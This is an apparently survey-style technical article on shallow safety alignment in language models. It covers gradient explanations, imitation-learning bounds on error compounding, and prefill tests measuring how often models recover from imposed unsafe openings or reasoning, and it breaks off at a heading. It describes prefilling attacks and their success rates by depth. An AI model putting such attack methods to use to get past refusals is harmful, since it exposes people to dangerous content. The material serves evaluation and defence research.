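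Young does not prove that prediction and leaves it for experiments to test. Past the horizon, expected harm is constant, so its covariance with any change is zero, even one that makes refusals far more common.

### Later refusal tokens are easy to predict

Supervised fine-tuning includes every token of a refusal in the loss, so coverage doesn't explain why the model learns so little from the later ones. Lyu and colleagues argue that this happens because a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. They call this tendency to continue in the same direction autoregressive consistency.

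The training signal falls on the first tokens because of the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.2, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.8. If a later token already has a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01, which is 80 times weaker.

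Lyu and colleagues extend this to the whole vocabulary. When the correct token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the squared sensitivity of the softmax to the scores is below $2\epsilon$. If the scores' sensitivity to the weights is at most $C$, the probabilities' sensitivity to the weights is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The gradient from late positions is therefore small at the start of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The proof then shows, step by step through training, that each small update leaves the late predictions nearly as confident as before, so the next update is small too.

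Probabilities near 0.5 don't support this form of the argument, though Lyu and colleagues accept them as support for a weaker version of their assumption. At 0.5, the push on the correct token is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the first token in the example above. The mathematical limit is also no constraint at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where it equals 1, because every probability distribution satisfies it, including the one at the first position.

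Length makes the problem worse because later tokens far outnumber early ones in a long response. Qi and colleagues quote a Llama refusal of 325 tokens. If the first five each have a push of 0.8 and the other 320 each have a push of 0.5, the totals are 4 and 160. These sums greatly overstate the combined effect, since pushes in different directions partly cancel, but they show that a modest drop per token is not enough to concentrate the signal at the start.

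The argument is stronger if it relies on the base model's accuracy rather than its confidence. Suppose half of the refusals in the training data continue with one word and half with another, and the base model gives each word a probability of 50%. Each example pushes the words' scores with a strength of 0.5, but the pushes point in opposite directions and cancel on average. In general, the average gradient on a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. Training on later refusal tokens will therefore change the model little if its probabilities are already close to those frequencies, even though it is never certain of the next word. The experiment that gave base models a refusal phrase supports this version only indirectly. The models mostly went on to write harmless text, but that text may still differ in wording from the training data.

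The theorem's limit on the learning rate also means that it can describe training that teaches refusal only if token scores at early positions are much more sensitive to the weights than those at late positions. Suppose the base model gives later tokens a probability of at least 99%, and the theorem's guarantee is that late predictions stay within 0.1 of the base model's. The limit then allows the difference between any two token scores at a late position to change by at most about 0.46 over the whole of training. If the scores at the first position were no more sensitive, the probability of a refusal could rise from 20% to only about 28%.

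There is also evidence that DPO can move late predictions a long way. The 27-fold reduction in the standard DPO baseline above would take a token from 50% to about 2%. The softmax helps explain this. The gradient shrinks as training pushes a confident prediction up toward 1, but when training pushes a confident prediction down, as DPO does with harmful responses, the gradient starts small and grows as the model becomes less sure. In that case, late predictions stay close to the base model's only if training stops soon enough.

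Even where the account of Lyu and colleagues holds, it explains only part of the failure to recover. If the model learned a great deal from later refusal tokens, it would mostly learn how to continue a refusal. It would still have no examples of turning back from a harmful prefix, so any ability to do so would have to generalize from training on other text. Lyu and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion and propose training models to return to a refusal from harmful text at any position.

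### Path length through the network

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to how gradients flow through the model. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency, while attention over a long context dilutes the gradients of later tokens. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms in the loss. An earlier version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, presents this as the first full explanation of the pattern.

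This account has weak support. In a transformer, the prediction at position 200 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at position 1, and attention links it directly to every earlier token. Long chains were a problem in older recurrent networks, which passed information one token at a time. Attention over more text may weaken the gradient that reaches any one earlier token, but all positions share the same weights, and the gradient for those weights is the sum over every path.

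The second part of the argument is correct in that later losses send gradient back through the model's internal representation of earlier text. But this gradient affects how the model represents early tokens, not how strongly it learns to predict them. The same effect would apply to the user's request, which comes before the whole response.

Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and Lyu and colleagues found that the probability base models assign to the correct token rises after the first few positions. This shows that the loss doesn't inherently prevent training from reaching later positions. It doesn't rule out some weakening of the gradient there, because more context makes later tokens easier to predict.

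Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position but report no measurements of it. Their evidence is the KL profile and the counts of base-favoured tokens, which describe the result of training and fit the other explanations equally well. The success of their remedy does not show which explanation is right either, because the remedy trains on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful responses and so adds the prefixes that ordinary training lacks.

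Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but in a model that was already aligned. When they fine-tuned this Llama model on 100 harmful examples, both the loss and the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens. This is expected if gradients are larger for tokens the model gives low probability, because the model gave high probability to refusing and the examples began by complying.

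Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern with two harmless datasets, one of database queries and one of dialogue summaries. They trace it to the model's tendency to start with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples went straight to the answer. Most of the damage to safety also occurred during these early updates. Within ten gradient steps, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 13.6% on the first dataset and to 22.1% on the second. After more than 600 steps, it had reached only 14.9% and 25.5%.

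Adding the model's usual opening phrase to each example should remove most of the early peak if surprise causes it, but leave the peak in place if path length does. Qi and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they attribute the peak to a specific mismatch between the model and the data, whereas almost any text should produce a similar peak if path length were the cause.

### Moving the point of decision

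Another way to separate the explanations is to change where a response becomes safe or harmful. *ShallowDefend* does this by having the model commit to a decision before it replies, and the divergence that training causes is largest near that decision. Overwriting the decision also changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so the decision influences the reply rather than just labeling it.

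This fits Young's account well, since the largest change is near the token that matters most for harm rather than at the start. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that training always changes early positions most. The fit is not exact, because training also made the reply itself safer, beyond the effect of the decision. The reply may still have carried some information about harm, or shared weights may have spread the change to later tokens.

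*SAVeR²* goes further in the same direction, reporting a sustained divergence that it interprets as a lasting change in both the reasoning and the final answer. Training can therefore change a next-token predictor's predictions throughout a response, but the divergence profile alone doesn't show whether the rewards delayed the point at which a response is settled as harmful or harmless, or the late changes were side effects.

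A developer with access to the training run can investigate the cause more directly. They can count how many sampled responses contain a harmful prefix, and how many of those turn back, to see whether the model had any chance to learn recovery. They can also score the responses that turn back with the reward model to see whether recovery would have scored better. If such responses are common and score well but the model still doesn't learn from them, the next step would be to measure the gradient at each token position during alignment. If they are almost absent, as the coverage argument predicts, longer training on the same kind of samples will probably help little.

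## Estimating how errors build up over a long response

If training teaches a model little about later tokens, the damage depends on how often the model errs there and how long it stays off course afterwards. Research on imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations, offers ways to estimate that damage. Text generation can be described in these terms, with the request and prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and the writer of the training text as the expert. Next-token training corresponds to behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which the learner predicts the expert's action in states that the expert reached.

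In use, the model also reaches states produced by its own earlier output, and this mismatch with its training is called exposure bias. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how the mismatch can cause one mistake to lead to many more. The theory applies most directly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning already trains on the model's own responses.

### Linear and quadratic growth

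Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length. Suppose the learner errs with probability $e$ at each step as long as it is in a state the expert could have reached, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first error, the learner stays in such states. The chance that it has erred by step $t$ is at most $te$. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every step from then on, so over $T$ steps the expected extra cost is at most

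$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} te = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \le eT^2$$

The theorem requires only that the error rate average $e$ over the steps, so the full $eT^2$ is possible. If all the errors fall on the first step, that step's error rate is $eT$, and each error spoils all $T$ steps. If a learner can't recover, its early errors do the most damage.

If each error costs only a step or so, the total is of order $eT$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a bound that covers the range in between. Imagine that the expert performs the whole task, then hand its steps over to the learner one at a time. Each handover changes the outcome only if the learner would choose differently from the expert at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one such deviation can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the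 $T$ handovers gives

$$\text{cost of learner} \le \text{cost of expert} + uTe$$

If the expert can repair a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with length. If not even the expert can repair it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Both papers use the symbol $e$ for the error rate, but they define it over different states. In the quadratic bound, $e$ is the learner's error rate in the expert's states, while in the linear bound it is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, where it may be far higher. A low loss on held-out text shows only that the first rate is low, so it supports only the quadratic guarantee.

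### Two states and a thousand tokens

A small model makes the difference concrete. A response is either on track or off track. At each token, an on-track response goes off track with probability $e$, and an off-track response returns with probability $r$, which is the recovery probability. Starting on track, the chance of being off track after $t$ tokens is

$$p_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1-(1-e-r)^t\right)$$

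Take $e = 0.0001$ and a response of 1,000 tokens. On average there are about 0.1 departures per response. Without recovery, a departure at a random point leaves about 500 tokens still to come, so about 50 tokens are off track on average. If the model takes 20 tokens on average to return ($r = 0.05$), the same 0.1 departures cost only about 2 tokens. Summing $p_t$ gives more exact figures and shows what happens in a longer response:

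| Average time to recover | Off-track tokens in 1,000 | Off-track tokens in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48 | 3,680 |
| 2,000 tokens | 41 | 1,390 |
| 200 tokens | 16 | 192 |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 20 |

Making the response ten times as long multiplies the total by ten if the model recovers quickly and by about 76 if it never recovers. Recovery helps only if it is quick compared with the length of the response. Over 1,000 tokens, a model that needs 2,000 tokens to recover does hardly better than one that never recovers.

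Recovery also has to be much more likely than error. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from 2006 in which a sequence predictor with error rate $e$ makes an expected

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes. This is exactly what the two-state model gives when $r = e$, so that only a second lucky accident undoes the first. With the numbers above it comes to about 47 mistakes, nearly as many as with no recovery at all.

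All four models in the table have the same error rate on expert-written text, 0.01%, so testing them only on such text wouldn't distinguish them. On their own text, the model that never recovers is off track at 4.8% of tokens, and the one that recovers fastest is off track at 0.2%. The difference between each of these figures and 0.01% measures exposure bias.

The averages come from a very uneven distribution. About nine in ten 1,000-token responses contain no departure, whether or not the model can recover. Without recovery, each of the others is off track for about 500 tokens. The number of off-track tokens is the wrong measure of harm if the harm is complete within the first few of them. It is a better measure for a long piece of ordinary work, where a later passage can correct an earlier one.

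### Training on the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that aims at the error rate that matters in use. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on those demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task and records the states it reaches, including those that follow from its mistakes.
3. The expert marks what it would have done in each of these states.
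4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.

Optionally, the expert makes some of the choices during the second step, so that the early, inaccurate learners don't fill the data with states a better learner would never reach.

Let $e_N$ be the error rate of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. DAgger guarantees that at least one of the policies it learns has an extra cost of at most $uTe_N$ plus a constant, provided the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger beat earlier approaches at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., and was competitive with the best methods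 on handwriting recognition.

DAgger can't make $u$ small. If the expert can't recover well from a state, the expert's labels don't help. DAgger also needs an expert who will label flawed states, and ordinary text rarely contains such labels. Training on recovery examples, which a later section covers, supplies them artificially.

More importantly for safety, DAgger collects only the states that the learner reaches. If a model nearly always refuses immediately, it produces few harmful prefixes, so DAgger, like RLHF, has too few of them to train on.

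### The argument that long responses must fail

The best-known claim about compounding error in language models needs only one line of algebra. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, lets $e$ be the probability that a token takes the response outside the set of correct answers. A response of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

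LeCun concludes that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The chance of a correct response falls quickly if the per-token error rate $e$ is large. When $e$ is 1%, the chance is about 37% after 100 tokens and 13% after 200. When $e$ is 0.01%, it is still 90% after 1,000 tokens and takes about 6,900 tokens to fall to one half. For any fixed $e$ above zero, the chance approaches zero as the response gets longer.

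Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone.

Independence is the least important of these assumptions. If $e$ is the chance of a first error given that everything so far is correct, the formula follows from multiplying conditional probabilities, however errors cluster after the first. The argument does depend on the other two.

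A response that contains an error can still be correct if fixing the mistake within the response is allowed and the model is still able to do it, but if every token must be right, a single error makes the response wrong by definition. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that models that reason in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error rises and then falls. In the two-state model with recovery in 20 tokens, the chance of being on track at the end levels off at 99.8% as the response gets longer, whereas with the same $e$ and no recovery it goes to zero.

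The algebra still holds if $e$ counts only mistakes that the model will never repair, but an ordinary per-token error rate doesn't isolate those mistakes. Miranda proposes fitting both models to measurements of success at different lengths, particularly for systems with a checker that can reject a bad step, but reports no results.

A constant error rate is also doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write

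$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$ falls towards zero as context accumulates. Whether this avoids exponential decay depends on how $k$ grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it grows more slowly than $n$ and may even stop growing, but the measurement they rely on is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays fixed, $k$ is simply $0.09n$ and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They present the model as a synthesis of other work and don't fit it to data, so for now it is a plausible objection without much evidence for the part that matters.

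The error rate could also rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error adds to the chance of the next. If $\bar q$ is the probability that a step fails when all earlier steps were correct, and $c$ measures the influence of earlier errors, the failure probability at step $t$ is roughly $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. When both are 1%, the failure probability is 1% at the first step and about 2.7% at the hundredth. This model is not fitted to data either, and it leaves out recovery, but it shows that dropping the assumption of a constant rate doesn't necessarily make the estimate more optimistic.

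Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) raise a different objection in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The formula describes a model that predicts well on correct prefixes but then fails to carry out what it has learned. A program wrapped around the model could check for errors, back up and try another token. They worry more that training on given text may not produce a good predictor in the first place.

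Their example is a graph in which several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. During training it sees the correct path so far, so it can find each later step by looking up the single edge that leads onward. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal. Two architectures failed to learn the task, although it is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal. The error rate was far from constant, because the difficulty was almost entirely in one early token, and once that token was wrong, no correct continuation existed. The first choice determines the outcome here, as it does in a refusal, but for the opposite reason, since the decisive token got too little useful training signal.

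### When length need not matter

The quadratic bound seemed to show that behaviour cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions the loss in performance doesn't depend on length at all. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

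$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the largest total reward for a task, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the learner can choose from, and $n$ is now the number of complete demonstrations. The learner's expected reward is compared with the expert's.

Older analyses first bounded the error rate per step, then multiplied it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that the learner and the expert disagree *anywhere* in a whole task. A deterministic expert and the learner pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's. A disagreement can lose at most $R$. Training with the log loss, the usual loss for language models, amounts to choosing the model that gives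 whole demonstrations the highest probability, and standard statistical results then limit the chance of a disagreement to order $\log|\Pi|/n$.

The conditions are strict:

- The learner has to train with the log loss. Counting mistakes step by step does not give the same guarantee.
- The set of available models must contain the expert exactly.
- The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer. A single score for the whole response satisfies this. If reward accumulates token by token, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly.
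- The complexity of the model class, $\log|\Pi|$, must not grow with length either. This is plausible when all positions share the same weights. If each position had its own, the bound would gain another factor of $T$.

The guarantee is weaker when the expert's choices are partly random, as they are when people write text. In general, the loss then shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times the data rather than twice. The guarantee still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded. If reward accumulates by token, the number of demonstrations required can grow with $T^2$.

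Experiments partly support this. Learners with the same architecture as their experts did no worse on longer tasks when they controlled a walking figure or played an Atari game. But in the test closest to language, where a transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, its shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the task, because the expert needed a more complex network for longer sequences, judging by the size of its weights. That is consistent with the theorem, but it means length is irrelevant only if longer responses are no harder to write.

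The result also changes the case for DAgger. When the model class contains the expert and positions share weights, no interactive method can improve on these guarantees for every class. Interaction can still help on some tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the correction for a wrong first action is easy to learn. DAgger solves it in a few rounds, while a method that only sees demonstrations needs more of them as the first action gets more complex. The task is artificial, as they acknowledge, but it shows that learning to recover from an error can take much less data than learning to avoid it.

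### When no available model matches the target

A language model of limited size can't exactly reproduce the distribution of everything people write. Researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the set of models training can choose from doesn't contain the target distribution. The natural benchmark is then the best model in the set.

To compare models over whole responses, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use the squared Hellinger distance,

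$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no response in common. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the average scores under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $D_H$. The aim is a guarantee of the form

$$D_H^2(\text{learned}, \text{target}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \text{target}) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

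The factor $C$ measures how much training amplifies the unavoidable error, and the question is how it grows with length.

With the log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$, even with unlimited data and well-behaved models. It can be infinite if a model may give zero probability to something that does occur. For models that never underestimate a token's probability by more than a factor of $W$, Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper bound of about $T\log W$ at a fixed level of confidence. They also prove that no method that builds its model one position at a time can do better than order $T$ in the worst case. That proof uses models with separate parameters for every position and a best-in-class error of only $2^{-T}$, so it provides little evidence about how large the effect is in practice.

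A different estimator, which compares candidate models on whole responses, achieves a constant $C$. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid the amplification. But the estimator must search over pairs of models, so it is impractical for large model classes.

In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) determine how well an efficient method can perform in one restricted setting. The vocabulary has two tokens, and the model computes each token's probability from fixed features through a bounded set of $d$ parameters shared across all positions. The learner must return a model from that same class, and the benchmark is again the best model in the class by squared Hellinger distance. They give an algorithm with a factor of order $\min(d,\sqrt{T})$ whose running time grows only as a power of the problem size. They also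 prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{T}$ for every number of parameters, assuming that certain hard search problems have no efficient randomised solution (NP is not contained in BPP).

Ignoring constants throughout, if the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the target, its average quality is within 1 percentage point of the target's. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a factor of $T$ raises the squared distance to 0.1 and the possible loss of quality to about 32 points. A factor of $\sqrt{T}$ raises the possible loss to about 6 points. These are worst cases for particular constructions, and neither paper estimates the factor for a real language model.

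Jiang and colleagues also give a small example in which the amplification arises without exposure bias. One in every $T$ requests calls for a response made entirely of ones, and the rest call for fair coin flips. A single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 controls the model's responses to both kinds. At $\theta = 0$, the model always flips a fair coin, which is perfect for the common requests and useless for the rare one. At $\theta = 1$, the probability of a one rises to 73% for the rare request and, if $T = 1{,}000$, to about 50.8% for the common ones.

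The log loss is lower at $\theta = 1$ than at $\theta = 0$. Choosing $\theta = 1$ lowers the loss by about 380 over the whole response in the rare case, which averages to 0.38 per request because only one request in 1,000 is rare. It raises the loss by about 0.12 in the common case. The Hellinger distance is smaller at $\theta = 0$, because getting a request of probability $\rho$ completely wrong can add at most $2\rho$ to the distance. By that standard, training on the log loss makes nearly every response slightly worse in order to improve one in a thousand.

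A method with a better amplification factor matches typical responses better, but it may do so by matching unusual ones less well, and a safety engineer might care most about a rare request.

### Refusal as a state the model can't leave

The bounds so far concern imitation in general. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, apply similar ideas to refusals to study how far into a response safety training should reach. They treat generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. This is valid if the state includes the whole prefix, but the number of states is then enormous.

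Some states are harmful, and the model counts as safe if the probability of ever reaching one is below a small threshold. Under this definition, a response that enters a harmful state counts as a failure even if it then turns back. Kao and colleagues also assume that refusal is absorbing, meaning that once a response begins to refuse, it never leaves that state. This is optimistic for a short refusal phrase, since the base models that Qi and colleagues tested sometimes wrote a harmful answer after one.

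Their main theorem describes how fine-tuning could bring about such a state. It assumes that each training step adds a shrinking correction to the table of transition probabilities, with the correction at step $t$ proportional to $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. If the corrections are large enough and training runs for more than

$$\frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma} - 1$$

steps, the probability of leaving a refusal falls to $\delta$ or less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this takes 65 steps.

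In the worked example, before training, a refusing response continues to refuse with probability 0.7, and a non-refusing one switches to refusal with probability 0.2. Training changes only the first probability and leaves the second, the recovery probability, at 0.2. Adding up the corrections by the paper's formula raises the first to about 1.5, which is too large for a probability, so Kao and colleagues rescale the values in their numerical experiments. The theorem is therefore about continuing a refusal once it has begun, and a model could satisfy it without ever turning back from a harmful opening. The assumption that fine-tuning adds fixed corrections to a transition table is also hard to connect with gradient descent on shared weights, where a change for one prefix affects many others.

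### Prefixes the model would hardly ever write

The imitation bounds all average over a distribution of text. The quadratic bound uses the expert's text, and DAgger uses the learner's. The Hellinger guarantees compare the distributions of whole responses to requests like those in the training data. These averages suit drift that arises in ordinary use, from the model's own slips or from length, because a rare slip does little damage on average. They still need the right error rate and a realistic value for recovery, both of which developers have to measure on long responses.

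The situation is different when someone other than the model chooses how a response opens. Suppose two models behave identically except after certain harmful openings, which each of them writes once in a million responses. After such an opening, one model always recovers and the other never does. The squared Hellinger distance between them is at most 0.000002, and on any quality score from 0 to 1 their averages differ by at most one in a million. The difference would matter in about a thousand of a billion ordinary responses, but in every response where a user supplied one of those openings.

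## Testing recovery from an unsafe opening

The only reliable way to learn how a model continues an unsafe opening it didn't choose is to supply such openings and count how often it recovers. The tester pairs each request with one complete unsafe response. The model receives the request and the first $d$ tokens of that response, then writes the rest. The tester varies the depth $d$ while keeping the request fixed.

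The test can yield two rates at each depth. The recovery rate $R(d)$ is the share of requests on which the model turns back from the unsafe opening. The harmful-continuation rate $H(d)$, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share on which it continues with harmful content. The two rates can add up to less than one because the model may also become incoherent, change the subject or write something too vague to be useful.

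Every test needs a baseline at depth zero, where the model receives the ordinary request with no unsafe opening supplied. If the model already answers most harmful requests at depth zero, it has little trained refusal behaviour to return to, so a low recovery rate at depth 50 is not evidence of shallow alignment in particular.

### Recovery rates by depth

In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same 330 requests and harmful answers as in their KL profile, using GPT-4 to judge the output. With no opening supplied, the model almost never produced harmful content. The rate of harmful output was 42.1% when the model was given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

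Most of the increase in harmful responses therefore came from the first five tokens. The next 35 added 15 percentage points, and the last 20 of those added less than one. This is consistent with the model's safety depending heavily on how its response begins. But even after 40 tokens, 43% of the responses were not harmful, so an unsafe opening was far from guaranteeing a harmful answer.

Small differences in such results mean little. Qi and colleagues report a spread of 0.4 to 2.5 points, but it comes from repeating the test three times on the same requests, so it leaves out variation from the choice of requests. For 330 randomly chosen requests and a rate near one half, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. Even if a model never continued harmfully in 330 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

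Zhang and colleagues tested newer models at much greater depths in October 2025. Well-aligned models rarely write long harmful responses, so the researchers took the openings from a deliberately misaligned model, whose responses averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then checked whether the tested model refused within 50 tokens of the end of the opening. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the refusal rates of several open models fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens, as mentioned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers describe as strongly and deeply aligned, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

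By 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B almost never recovered. It refused in 0.4% of cases on AdvBench, 1.3% on HEx-PHI and none on the two other sets of requests.

A refusal rate over 50 tokens can be converted into the recovery probability per token. If the rate over the window is $q$ and the probability is the same at every token, then

$$r = 1-(1-q)^{1/50}$$

A 10% recovery rate within the 50-token window implies a recovery probability of about 0.21% per token. If that probability held throughout the response, the model would recover within 500 tokens about 65% of the time, and the 50-token window would badly understate its ability to recover. The results at greater depth suggest that it doesn't hold, since Gemma's 0.4% rate at depth 500 implies only about 0.008% per token.

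Testing several depths gives a better estimate of what happens over a long response. If $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_m$ are the rates in successive windows, the chance of turning back in at least one of them is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-q_j)$$

Suppose a model's recovery rate is 10% in the window after token 25, 5% in the next, 2% in the one after that and 0.5% in each of the following seven. The model would then recover somewhere in those 500 tokens about 19% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the first window alone. This assumes that the model's own harmful text affects its later behaviour in the same way as the supplied text, which may not be true. Letting the model finish and judging the whole continuation is safer where the budget allows.

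### When the opening is a piece of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so there are two places where someone could impose an opening. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested the earlier one. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning on a harmful request and had another model continue from there to a final answer. Most of the models came from DeepSeek, which made them by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own large reasoning model. GPT-4o judged the final answers to 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The safety score is the percentage that it judged safe:

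| Model | No reasoning supplied | 200 words from DSQwen-1.5B | 200 words from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

Work from 2026 thus finds the weakness at later positions too, since 200 words is far more than the first few tokens. DSQwen-32B dropped the most, losing 37 points. It started as the safest of the DeepSeek models and ended below both the 14-billion-parameter model and the Llama model. Someone who ranked these models by their ordinary safety scores would have picked the wrong one for a setting where users can supply reasoning.

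Peng and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 36.4% with the weaker model's reasoning and rose by an average of 91.7% with the safer model's. Those are relative changes, and the average rise depends heavily on DSQwen-1.5B, whose score more than tripled from a very low base. In percentage points, the average fall was about 21 and the average rise about 20, so the two effects were roughly equal in size.

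In two cells of the table, the model continues from its own reasoning, so these cells serve as a control. DSQwen-1.5B moved from 14.01 to 13.31 and DSQwen-32B from 72.20 to 74.44. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so cutting the reasoning off and resuming it doesn't seem to matter by itself.

The results for Qwen3-4B, which is from a different family, are harder to interpret. It often recovered from the weak model's reasoning, giving a safe answer about three times in four. But its score also fell by 11 points with reasoning from the safer model, DSQwen-32B. Unfamiliar text may do some harm whatever its content. It is also possible, and perhaps more likely, that the supplied reasoning was worse than what Qwen3-4B would have written, because DSQwen-32B is safe only compared with the other DeepSeek models and scores 23 points below Qwen3-4B. A test using reasoning from an unrelated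 model at least as safe as Qwen3-4B would separate the two explanations.

The openings in this experiment were also milder than those in the depth tests. Peng and colleagues used whatever the weak model, DSQwen-1.5B, wrote first, and some of those passages may do little more than restate the request. DSQwen-1.5B went on to give a safe answer 14% of the time. The scores therefore measure how sensitive a model is to a poor start, and uniformly harmful reasoning would probably have lowered them further. The judge also saw only the final answer, so a model could reason through harmful material, decline at the end and count as safe. Scoring answers this way is reasonable only if users never see the reasoning.

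### Choosing the text to impose

Measuring the length of an unsafe opening in tokens is convenient, but it makes models hard to compare because they divide text differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the same text produces roughly 30% more tokens in Claude Fable 5 than in Claude models before Opus 4.7. A 100-token opening for Fable 5 would therefore contain about a quarter less text than one for those earlier models. Counting words, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

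Longer prefixes may also contain more harmful content. The first 25 tokens of a harmful response may be a heading and a polite introduction, while the first 100 may include something dangerous. If a model recovers less often from the 100-token prefix, the cause could be its length or its content. A tester can separate the two by marking where the harmful content begins in each response and also reporting recovery relative to that point.

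A long supplied opening may already extend past Young's harm horizon, in which case a refusal prevents little harm. The person who supplied the opening already had that text, so the misuse risk depends on how much the continuation adds. When the model wrote the unsafe text itself, everything before the refusal is also new, so early recovery is much more valuable.

The source of the opening also matters. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used text from a different model, which keeps the openings identical for every model under test, but the style may be unlike anything the tested model would write. That could make the model worse at recovering, as the Qwen3-4B result suggests, or better, if it treats the text as someone else's work. Tsui's results on self-correction give some reason to expect better recovery. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the ability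 to recognise such text "prefill awareness" and measures it separately.

Harmful responses written by the model itself, collected for example by sampling it many times, would give a better estimate of how well it recovers from its own slips. A well-aligned model will produce few of them. A version of the model with its safety training removed can supply more, though removing the training may have changed its style a little. If recovery is similar with text from other sources, that text is good enough and easier to get.

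### Deciding what counts as turning back

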